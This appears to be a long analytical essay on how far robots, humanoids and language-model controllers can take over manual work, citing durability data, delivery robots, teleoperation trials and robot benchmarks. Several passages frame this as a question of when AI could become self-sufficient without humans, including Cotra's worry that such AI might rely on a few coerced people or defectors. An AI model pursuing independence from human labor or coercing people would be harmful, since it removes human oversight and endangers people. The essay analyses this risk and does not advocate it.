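Car makers still assemble wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that carry power and signals around a vehicle, almost entirely by hand. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* reports that none can route a whole harness from end to end, and that laboratory robots are only beginning to route single wires into clamps. The wires have no fixed shape, nearly every harness variant is different, and low-wage labor has so far been cheaper than automation. For electronics assembly, *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* estimates that robots succeed at about 95% of pick-and-place work with rigid parts but cover only 30% to 50% of work that involves flexible cables, very tight connectors or careful insertion.

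Sewing is hard for the same reason. Fabric is limp, and some manufacturers have tried stiffening it with chemicals so that a robot can handle it like sheet metal. Robots have since become much better with loose cloth. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that GEN-1, a robot-control model that Generalist AI released in April 2026, folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help. Folding is still easier than sewing, which requires guiding two pieces of cloth under a moving needle. But an economy that existed only to build more machines would need few clothes, so sewing matters much more for human employment than for self-sufficient AI, while wiring matters for both.

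Shipyard welders work on irregular shapes inside cramped sections of the hull, in heat and fumes, and ordinary welding robots can't cope with the changing geometry. According to Policy Gradients, shipyards are starting to use AI-guided robots for narrow jobs but still rely on people for most of the welding. Grinding excess metal off castings and taking apart used electric-car batteries are also dangerous, and both have stayed manual because no two pieces are quite alike.

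A human shape wouldn't solve most of these problems. A floppy wire would move just as unpredictably in a humanoid's hands as in any other robot's grip, and a small welding machine on a track might fit into a hull more easily than a humanoid. Robots mostly need better control and touch, which could help robots of any shape. So the hard cases are stronger evidence that people will stay necessary for a while than that humanoids will replace them.

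Construction is more uncertain. Binder sketches two plausible machines, a small demolition robot with interchangeable tools for groundwork and a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket. Nobody sells general construction machines like these, which Binder attributes to the lack of software smart enough to run them. Binder also admits to not having checked construction work task by task.

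### Who would do the rebuilding

The main objection is that redesign itself takes labor and time. Sacra's *Humanoids Fit Existing Factory Workflows* quotes Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive of the humanoid maker Foundation, as saying "it's a tall order to expect a factory to completely retool." According to Sacra, traditional automation often requires 12 to 18 months of retrofitting before any savings appear. A humanoid could instead take over a job when someone quits. Pathak has a commercial interest in humanoids, but Policy Gradients and Forethought also expect them to be most useful early on. Humanoids might have to come first if old factories have to make the new machines.

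Binder replies that people can do the rebuilding. If automation cut the labor that construction needs to a tenth of today's level, the existing workforce could build ten times as much. Many people who had lost desk jobs would also be available, and AI could guide them through unfamiliar work. Forethought guesses that AI direction could make manual workers about twice as productive and their organizations three times as productive, while the number of manual workers doubled. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold before robots had replaced anyone. The estimate is very rough, partly because it assumes that AI can bring ordinary firms close to the level of the best ones. Forethought also notes that people may keep operating old machines while factories make new ones for robots, so the old machines may never need humanoid operators.

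This argument is fairly convincing about economic growth but much weaker about self-sufficiency. Humanoids could speed up the transition, but growth could take off without them as long as people were available and willing to do the work. If everyone died halfway through the rebuilding, though, the AIs would have many half-converted factories and nobody to finish them. A large stock of humanoids would then be far more useful to them than it was when people could do the work.

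Binder comes close to the case for humanoids on repair work, which even a completely rebuilt economy would need. Installation, maintenance and repair tasks make up about 6% of all labor in the automated economy. They vary too much for dedicated machines, and Binder expects "somewhat-humanoid" bodies to handle most of them. These robots wouldn't have to copy every human ability. People can push about three times as hard when braced against something firm, but a robot could clamp itself to a heavy cart instead of bracing.

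Airlines and data centers already swap out a whole broken module and repair it on a bench, and doing this more widely would remove many of the awkward jobs. The remaining work would mostly be done by touch in places nobody can see, such as on a connector behind a flange or a bolt deep inside a cabinet. Binder guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few percent of all tasks, with this kind of work high on the list. On older equipment, paying a person may remain cheaper.

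## The case that AI would go on relying on human workers

People might keep much more of the manual work than a few awkward repairs on old equipment. Lee expects this, because a robot that works in a laboratory is a long way from one that is cheap, durable and easy to fix. Forethought is far more optimistic about robots, but expects AI to make human workers much more productive before robots replace them. Both expect a period when AI could do most of the thinking while people still do much of the physical work, but they disagree about how long it would last.

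### From prototype to durable machine

Lee thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. In his debate with Cotra, he imagined an early prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years, and a cut finger heals on its own. Lee finds it much harder to predict when robots will be reliable enough to manage without people than how their cost will fall, because manufacturers can estimate how much each doubling of production will save them.

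Battery life is probably the easiest limitation to work around. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says most humanoids run for two to four hours per charge, while shifts last eight to 12 hours, and suggests swapping battery packs within minutes or fast charging during breaks. Agility's newest robots already charge faster and work longer between charges, according to Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*. A robot that stays in one place could also use a power cord. In October 2026 a Figure 03 walked 348 miles on a treadmill over nine days, and Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas* (2026) notes that it had a power cable attached. The walk is good evidence about the robot's legs, but it involved no lifting or gripping.

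Wear is a harder problem. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists worn joints, fatigued cables and failing seals among the limits on a humanoid's service life. Hands may be the weakest part. 彭 (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, quotes a manager whose company bought robot hands that broke after about 50 lifts of a 5-kilogram load. The maker called this an outlier and said its hands had survived up to a million cycles in loaded tests. An engineer at the warehouse robot company Geek+ gave a more typical figure of 300,000 to 500,000 grasps for leading hands. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand wears out in one or two months.

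Beijing's city government wants humanoids, by 2028, to run for more than 2,000 hours between failures on average, work for at least four hours on a battery, and have a design life of over five years (程, 2026, *2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住*). A robot that only just met the first target and ran non-stop would fail every 83 days on average, or about 22 times in five years. Makers of industrial arms claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. Stieler is skeptical of those numbers, partly because the same makers sell software that predicts breakdowns, but even a quarter of the lowest claim would be five times Beijing's target.

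There is little public evidence about how humanoids hold up over long periods. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that trials of two humanoid control systems don't show how either would perform over a working shift. Videos don't help much, since Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that one might show the only success in 100 attempts.

Some companies have begun to run longer tests. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes six humanoids from the Chinese company AGIBOT that worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished the shift, one walked out of the store after meeting a full rubbish bin it couldn't get around, and one couldn't stock shelves. The two failures look like problems with control rather than worn-out parts. In the same week, two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours with no reported malfunctions. This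 is encouraging, but eight hours is only 0.4% of 2,000 hours.

Hardware failures may become more frequent the longer a robot runs. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) attributes 11 of a game-playing robot's failures to hardware and nine to perception or reasoning. The hardware errors became noticeably more common after about five and a half hours of continuous running. The numbers are small and the robot isn't a humanoid, but it was doing much lighter work than a warehouse robot.

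### What breakdowns do to the hourly cost

A simple formula shows how much durability matters. If a robot costs P to buy and works for L hours over its life, and each repair costs R and comes after M hours of work, then each hour costs

P/L + R/M

plus electricity and computing. The table uses Todd's price of $100,000. The repair costs are assumptions, and the totals are rounded to ten cents.

| Working life (L) | Hours between failures (M) | Cost per repair (R) | Cost per hour |
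|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, non-stop | 168 (one week) | $5,000 | $33.60 |
| 3 years, non-stop | 168 (one week) | $1,000 | $9.80 |
| 3 years, one 8-hour shift a day | 2,000 | $1,000 | $11.90 |
| 3 years, non-stop | 2,000 | $1,000 | $4.30 |
| 5 years, non-stop | 2,000 | $1,000 | $2.80 |

The top row is close to Lee's example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week. Such a robot would be a bad deal, since Forethought puts the pay of US laborers at $13 to $26 an hour. But the second row suggests that a robot that broke down every week could still be worth using if someone could fix it on site for $1,000 and it worked about as fast as a person. Todd's maintenance estimate, a third of the purchase price each year, allows for a $1,000 repair about every 11 days.

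The formula leaves out the cost of stopping a production line, which could easily exceed the repair bill. It also treats all failures alike. The hands that broke after 50 lifts cost less than 10,000 yuan a pair, or roughly $1,400. Replacing a pair every month at that price would add about $1.90 an hour, which is half the hourly cost of buying the whole robot in the case where it runs non-stop for three years.

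Breakdowns also create work for people. Suppose a million robots run around the clock, each repair takes a technician four hours, and a technician works 2,000 hours a year. At one failure a week, the robots would need 52 million repairs a year, which would take about 104,000 technicians. At Beijing's target of one failure every 2,000 hours, they would need fewer than 9,000. That is about a twelfth as many technicians, while the hourly cost would fall by only a little more than half.

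For economic growth, either number of technicians is small compared with a million robots. But a self-sufficient AI population would need the robots to do all of the technicians' work. If they could, frequent breakdowns would mostly require spare parts. Lee said that AI could tolerate humanoids that broke every week if it needed only a thousand, because it could keep repairing or replacing them, but he thinks it would need vastly more.

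### Starship and Waymo

Lee bases his timeline on two kinds of robot he has covered as a journalist. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare in most places.

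Starship Technologies built its first prototype in 2014 and began its first commercial service in 2018. The yearly figures below are the differences between the running totals the company publishes.

| Year | Deliveries that year |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 250,000 |
| 2020 | 690,000 |
| 2021 | 1.4 million |
| 2022 | 1.8 million |
| 2023 | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 1.3 million |
| 2025 | 2.5 million |

Growth stalled for two years and then resumed. Twelve years after the prototype, the company has a little over 3,000 robots. Lee's low figure of 100 million humanoids is more than 30,000 times as many, so by this comparison his timeline of 10 to 20 years looks optimistic.

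In June 2026 Starship decided to leave US campuses, the setting of Lee's example. It had served more than 60 of them, according to *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026). Starship Technologies (2026) plans to move over 1,200 robots from campuses to grocery delivery, where it estimates a saving of $3 to $4 a trip compared with a courier. It also says its robots already make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland.

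Lee suspects that upkeep and thin margins slowed Starship down, and the numbers are consistent with that. If it had about 3,000 robots throughout 2025, each made only two or three deliveries a day to cover the cost of the machine and its maintenance. The robots also need people. Starship told a committee of the UK Parliament that its robots are 99% autonomous and that remote staff help in unfamiliar situations. *CostNav* (2025) quotes another delivery company whose employees clean, service and test the robots every morning before sending them out.

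Waymo's record is harder to interpret. Lee recalls that ten years ago its software handled about 99% of situations, and nobody could say how long the remaining errors would take to fix. As of October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*) and operated in 15 US metropolitan areas. In California it gave 1.5 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. The growth was uneven, partly because Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

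Waymo's cars still need human help regularly. Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that remote staff helped about four times per 100 rides between July and September. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so human help grew in proportion to driving. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but these figures fit the pattern Lee expects, in which machines do nearly all of the task and people are still needed in proportion to output.

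Waymo, however, plans to expand quickly. It wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 in 14 months means doubling about every six months. If Waymo succeeds, it may show that reliability takes many years but expansion can then be fast. Humanoid makers probably couldn't expand as easily, though. Waymo buys finished vehicles and adds its own computers and sensors, so carmakers have already solved most of the durability problem for it.

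Neither company's robots are closely comparable to factory robots, because they work on public streets, among pedestrians and under local rules, and a Starship robot saves only a few dollars at a time. Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, thought the incentive to automate a chip factory would be much stronger. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the staff saves their salaries but may not make the factory run faster. Forethought prefers to compare robots with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, each of which at some point doubled in number about every two years. But those products spread quickly after they worked well and buyers wanted them, and Lee's argument is mainly about how long humanoids will take to reach that stage.

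### People taking directions from AI

AI might be able to expand physical production before robots are available. In the first stage of Forethought's forecast, manual workers carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them and gives advice as they work. It also uses the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and it coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects, changing the plan as work progresses. Lee describes a similar arrangement, in which people wear cameras and the AI tells them exactly what to do through earpieces.

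Microsoft's automated repair tickets are a simple version of this. Forethought envisions a much more extensive version, in which AI would guide each step of the job. This stage needs advances only in software, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories, although regulation and people's reluctance to adapt could slow it down.

The table breaks Forethought's roughly tenfold estimate into its three parts, with a more cautious set of assumptions for comparison.

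| Source of the gain | Forethought's figure | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 |
| More people in manual work | 2 | 1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 12 | 3.8 |

Some evidence supports the figure for workers. Forethought cites a study of mostly manual jobs in which a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average. A worker three standard deviations above, about the best in 700, would then produce 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9. But these studies measure how much workers differ, not how much an average worker improves with an AI instructing them. Someone may be fast because of strength, steady hands or years of practice, which instructions can't supply right away. Still, Forethought thinks AI guidance might make people more productive than today's best workers.

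The gain for firms is less certain. Three papers on productivity differences imply that a firm two standard deviations above average produces 1.7 to 3.7 times as much as the average firm from the same inputs. Forethought stops at two standard deviations because AI without good robots can't quickly replace old equipment. But some of the best firms are presumably productive because they have the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the improvement twice. The AI would also have to know how the best factories operate, and much of that knowledge is unwritten.

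The doubling of the manual workforce has the weakest support. Forethought gives no source for it, saying only that this "could easily be another 2X" as people leave desk jobs. Twice as many workers wouldn't produce twice as much unless they also had more machines and materials. If the workforce doubles and the equipment stays the same, a standard textbook formula, in which labor accounts for about 60% of output, gives a gain of around 50%. Extra shifts could raise that, because many machines sit idle at night.

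Forethought seems to share some of these doubts. When it estimates how fast factories could build more factories, it describes a sixfold gain from better workers and firms as aggressive and instead uses a gain of two to four times. A roughly fourfold increase seems easier to defend than a tenfold one, and would still be enormous.

Cotra asked whether an AI population could get by with about a thousand people doing unskilled work under its direction. Lee thought it would take tens of millions because the leftover jobs are so scattered. He thought AI could in theory run a society this way at least a decade before robots could affordably replace the people, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. The number matters for safety because AI that needed tens of millions of workers would depend on broad cooperation. Cotra worries that if it needed only hundreds or thousands, a small group of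 coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

A large supply of guided workers might also delay robots. If millions of former office workers took up manual jobs, wages for those jobs could fall, and there would be fewer buyers for a robot that costs $9.80 an hour. But rising output would increase demand for labor, and Forethought is unsure which effect would be larger.

### How the wait could get shorter

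Strong demand could get robots through the durability stage faster than Starship managed. Tian's *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI industry under nationwide programme* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants key humanoid products in regular use in a number of workplaces by the end of 2026, and that it gave local governments and state-owned companies less than six months to show that this is practical. Beijing also has a new service platform that covers repairs and decommissioning (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). These deadlines and plans are better evidence that governments take repair seriously than that robots have become durable.

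Better AI could help with the engineering too, but testing would still take time. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* predicts that AI will reduce the number of prototypes engineers need to build, but not eliminate them. A simulation can suggest where to put the touch sensors in an artificial skin, for example, but it is a poor substitute for testing the material through a month of heavy use. Running a thousand robots at once would reveal common faults within weeks. Slow wear takes longer to find, although engineers can speed up the testing by overloading parts or running them nonstop, as Figure did with its treadmill.

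Robots could also avoid the parts that break most by using the crude hands that Lee thinks would be enough for most tasks. The Geek+ engineer said that two-fingered grippers have essentially no problem with lifespan, but can't handle the huge variety of products in a warehouse. Geek+ settled on three fingers, which leaves more room inside the hand for sturdy motors and cables. A factory has more control than a warehouse over what its robots pick up, and people working under AI direction could adapt the factory's machines to suit simpler hands.

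## Whether control or hardware limits what robots can do

Simple grippers last longer than humanlike hands, but a robot needs good control to do much with them. Binder is confident that better AI will provide that control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think. Inference Magazine is less optimistic, arguing that even with perfect software, today's robots could do only some useful tasks because their hands are too weak and have too little sense of touch.

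If control is the limit, better AI could make existing robots useful almost immediately. Isola points out that a language model in a data center can send commands to any robot with an internet connection, so a robot could become far more capable after a software update. If the limit is hands, touch sensors or actuators (the motors and other parts that move the joints), someone has to invent better ones, test them and find enough precision parts to build them in bulk.

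### What people can do through a robot

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, helps show whether control or hardware is the limit. If a skilled operator can do a job through a robot, the robot's hardware is good enough for that job, and only control keeps the robot from doing it alone. A reader of Inference Magazine similarly argued in a comment that people can learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a superintelligent AI ought to do at least as well.

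Failures are harder to interpret. The robot's body may be the cause, but so may the headset, gloves and cameras the operator uses to control it, which an AI wouldn't need.

Measurements suggest that operators can do many tasks through a robot, but very slowly. In one set of trials, seven people controlled two robot arms with five-fingered hands. They saw through the robot's cameras and wore gloves that could press on their fingertips when the robot touched something. They moved blocks over a partition, turned over lightweight pucks and set a table.

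| Measure | Own hands | Robot, touch feedback off | Robot, touch feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks moved | 63.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Seconds per success in setting the table | 1.6 | 75.4 | 56.3 |

One of the system's developers, who had about 30 hours of practice, succeeded every time with the pucks and the table, though each success at the table took 13.5 times as long as by hand. The developer was still 2.9 times faster than the average participant on the same machine, so a good part of the average participant's slowness came from a lack of skill at the controls. The hardware also contributed, because participants struggled to get a good grasp and the machine's bulky parts kept bumping into things. On the block test, two other remote-controlled systems scored 4.6 and 13.3 times worse than bare hands.

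Touch feedback helped on most measures, but success with the pucks fell by a fifth when the feedback was on. With so few participants, the drop may be due to chance.

Binder relies on older and more impressive examples, such as remote surgery, underwater construction, and the manipulators that operators have used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These clearly pass the teleoperation test, but they don't show that the work was quick or cheap. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only when a person couldn't be there, so employers presumably accepted slow, expensive machines because they had no alternative. The machines are also specialized. A surgical robot can stitch a blood vessel but couldn't lay pipe on the seabed, so the examples support Binder's case for many kinds of machine better than the case for one humanoid that does everything.

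Binder's other example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers that a cable opens and closes. It has no sense of touch, yet amputees have used such hooks to farm and weld, which is good reason to doubt that every manual job needs a humanlike hand. But the wearer still has a human arm to feel the weight of a load, can brace the load against their body and, in many cases, can use their other hand for the fiddly part. Binder also gives no figures for how long the work takes. A robot with a simple gripper would need sensors in its arm, or a second gripper, to get some of the same help.

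### Hands and touch

Brooks, whose own company builds wheeled warehouse robots, thinks humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. In 2025 Figure and Tesla were both planning to train their robots on video of people doing chores, hoping that enough video would teach robots to use their hands, as text had taught language models to write. Brooks objects that the earlier successes in machine learning depended on engineers first putting the raw data into a suitable form. They split speech into frequency bands, kept neighboring pixels in an image next to each other, and cut text into common words and parts of words.

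Much of that preparation drew on existing technology for recording and sending speech, pictures and writing. There is no comparable standard way to record what a hand feels and play it back, so a video of someone buttoning a shirt leaves out much of what their fingers are responding to.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in which a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several matches and took four times as long.

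She still lit the match. Losing touch in her fingertips slowed her down but didn't stop her, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice. Taking four times as long might be acceptable for a robot. The fairly durable humanoid in the earlier example cost $4.30 an hour before electricity and computing. At a quarter of human speed, it would cost $17.20 to do what a person does in an hour, which is within the $13 to $26 an hour that US laborers earn.

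Robot hands are also weaker than human hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, according to the newsletter Construction Physics, quoted in Inference Magazine. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could hold 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand only 4. Industrial arms with simple grippers can lift far more than a person, but electric motors work poorly when engineers shrink them to fit inside a finger. Robot hands also differ in how many touch sensors they have. One had 17 and another, from Unitree, had 94.

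The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding several alternatives. One is a stack of soft layers that squeezes together when a current passes through it. Others replace gearboxes with magnets or use artificial muscle fibers. ARIA (2026) also describes an electronic skin that the company Touchlab showed on a Shadow hand in June 2026. A hand fitted with the skin can hold ice without dropping it, and Touchlab designed the skin to fit more than 80% of grippers. Touch is hard to measure partly because the sensor is part of the contact, whereas a camera works from a distance.

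Researchers can also collect touch data. Brooks describes a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand about 10 centimeters from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, whose sensors record each contact. Agrawal largely shares Brooks's view of the problem. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that he thinks "we have to master physics" for robots to work like humans.

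Other researchers are testing how much robots can do without touch. Brooks cites a colleague, Benjie Holson, who proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of 15 chores that any eight-year-old can do. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had tried several of them. One of its robots opened a lockbox and a door with a key, which Holson called very hard without force sensing. However, the company's success rate across the tasks it tried was only about 52%. The robot also lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

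Video has also proved more useful than Brooks expected. Zheng and colleagues had already improved a robot's success on fine tasks by adding human video to its training. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure's robots became six times as successful at chores after the company began paying people to film themselves. If that refers to a success rate, the rate must have started below 17%, which left plenty of room to improve. Neither result shows that video alone can produce human dexterity.

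Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn which movement to make in response to current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Researchers have begun to work on this. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes an NVIDIA robot model that can use about a thousand times as much recent experience as earlier models.

Brooks forecast that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts his forecast with that of NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who called capable humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Brooks's date already looks too late. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If that saves CATL money, minimal dexterity has become profitable about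 a decade earlier than Brooks forecast.

### What robots could do at the start of 2026

Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), the most careful public survey of what robots could do by themselves at that point. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape, excluding those that followed a script or had a human operator. The table covers the 11 tasks that involve handling objects.

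| Task | Stage | Best reliability | Speed | Shown in new settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | In commercial use | Over 99% | About human | Thousands of kinds of item |
| Sorting packages | Works in the lab | 95% | 4 times slower | No |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | Often 5 to 10 times slower | New homes and items |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Often fails on the first try | Slow | New homes and items |
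| Inserting small objects | Limited | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower | No |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Limited | 100% for four rigid plugs in open ports | 27 seconds a plug | No |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Limited | No robot does the whole job | From 40% to over 4 times slower | Some parts |
| Watering plants | Limited | Spills water | Within 2 times human | No |
| Taking out the trash | Limited | Only parts of the job | About 10 times slower | No |
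| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Only fragments | Unknown | No |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Only fragments | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | No |

The other three tasks involved navigation. Robots were already doing commercial underwater inspections, and companies were piloting robots that delivered food and carried people through large buildings. Navigation requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can be 10 centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

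Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle. A robot that works 20 hours a day at 40% of human speed does as much as a person on an eight-hour shift. At a quarter of human speed, it would do five-eighths as much, which could be enough if the robot were cheap. Slowness matters more on a production line, where one slow station delays all the others.

Transfer, which means using a skill with new objects or in new places, is a greater concern. In most demonstrations, the robot had trained on one task in one setting. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. But commercial customers used DYNA's robots only for simple, uniform items such as towels. If a robot can do only the task it trained on, a specialized machine will usually do it better.

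Poor transfer to new settings is mainly a control problem, because a robot's hands don't change when it moves to a new kitchen. Good hands are of little use if the robot can't locate what it needs to handle. Google DeepMind's shoelace-tying robot succeeded 70% of the time with an easy setup and 40% with a messy one, even though it had 1,000 more demonstrations of the messy version to learn from.

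The review's evidence on humanoids is mixed. A humanoid from Figure handled the package sorting, but a fixed arm and a specialized box-unloading robot did the best warehouse work. Rivière and Denain thought the human shape was rarely best for industrial jobs but more of an advantage in homes, where people can't rearrange everything to suit a robot.

### Putting language models in control

Robot companies usually train a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions into movements. They start with a fairly small language model and train it on recordings of robots at work, often with people controlling them remotely. The blogger ameliakmichael points out that the small language model already understands instructions well enough, so progress in chatbots hasn't led directly to better robots.

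Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, might bypass this process. They could operate robots directly, or use a VLA for the fine movements and make the larger decisions themselves. They could also build simulations realistic enough to replace most robot recordings, or work out from ordinary video how a robot should move. In that case, forecasts based on how fast companies collect robot data would underestimate the pace of progress. The blogger's main caveat is that skilled movement may require data that can only come from running real robots for a long time.

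In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in July at the AI company Anthropic. They had language models move a simulated arm step by step for tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model succeeded 5.5% of the time, and several never succeeded. Models did far better when they could accept or change the movements a VLA proposed, but the VLA did better still on its own because the models kept overriding its good proposals. But on three new tasks that the VLA always failed, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

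Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that could report which object was at a given point in the camera image and how far away it was. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The arm hadn't changed, so many of the earlier failures must have come from misjudging position. Models had similar trouble with real robots. Claude Opus 4.6 classed a trash can as safely to one side, then walked a robot dog into it and dragged the can for a couple of meters.

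Humanoids were much harder to control. None of the models could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only one every few seconds, so the researchers had to pause the simulation while a model generated each command. A language model that runs a real humanoid will therefore need a separate, faster controller for balance, at least for now.

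Later models did much better. In EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), Claude wrote programs for two robot arms, which then ran them without its help. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers Ember-0, which tests two-armed robots on 16 tasks, 30 times each. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practiced a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 %* (2026) reports a factory trial of Google DeepMind's latest VLA on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids.

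| Source | Body | Controller | Size of test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | Two real arms | Programs by Claude Opus 5.5 | 240 trials | 92% |
| QbitAI | Two real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 16 tasks | 20% |
| QbitAI | Two real arms | GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 tasks | 41% |
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid | Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 trials | 43% |
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 trials | 61% |
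| Le Fil Robotique | Real humanoids | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 200 tasks | 96% |

The percentages aren't comparable between sources because the tasks differ. The most informative comparison is between the two QbitAI rows, which cover the same 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had twice its predecessor's success rate after two months. It tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The improvement came from a new model rather than a new hand, which strongly suggests that control had been the main limit on those tasks.

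In Artificial Analysis' test, every model could walk the humanoid to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed to fit a part onto a moving cart. But 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Figure's humanoid had already loaded a real dishwasher by February, about 40% slower than a person. Its hands differ from those of the Unitree robot in the test, but its success suggests that a humanoid body can do the job with the right controller.

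Language models have had more success controlling some other kinds of robots. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 operated a robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year earlier, though it still struggled to move a beach ball precisely. In drone tests that Anthropic describes, the best models nearly matched the reference performance on four of five tasks. Most of that work was flying, detecting and following, which require no gripping. If AI could run machines like these long before it could run a humanoid, that would favor Binder's mixture of bodies, at least at first.

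Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot controllers across many benchmarks, and language models now hold the top two places. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved in the year to August, rose sharply. These results count against claims that language models are too clumsy to control robots. Andon Labs, for example, had found "very little practical intelligence" when it put earlier models in charge of an office robot.

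However, the improvement may not come from general intelligence alone. Playground found that a language model's skill with robots usually matches its coding skill, but that GPT-6.2 Astra is much better with robots than its coding scores would predict. It suggests that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robot use. If so, frontier models still need robot-specific training, but they now get it from the companies that build them.

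There are also reasons not to extrapolate too quickly. Much of Playground's recent surge came from two models that appeared within eight days of each other. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* warns that developers start to game benchmarks once they become important. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation in a new test that the makers of Robots' Last Exam opened in November. The test uses scenes from real jobs, such as making milk tea and coffee.

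*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports an older figure, taken from Stanford's AI Index in April, that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. That figure now overstates how often robots in general fail, but it understates how often language models fail at tasks involving a dishwasher.

Hardware is most likely to limit robots when they repair parts that people can't see and have to fix by feel, because a gripper without a sense of touch can't detect whether a screw thread has caught. Self-sufficient AI would need robots with a better sense of touch, or equipment that never needs repairs out of sight.

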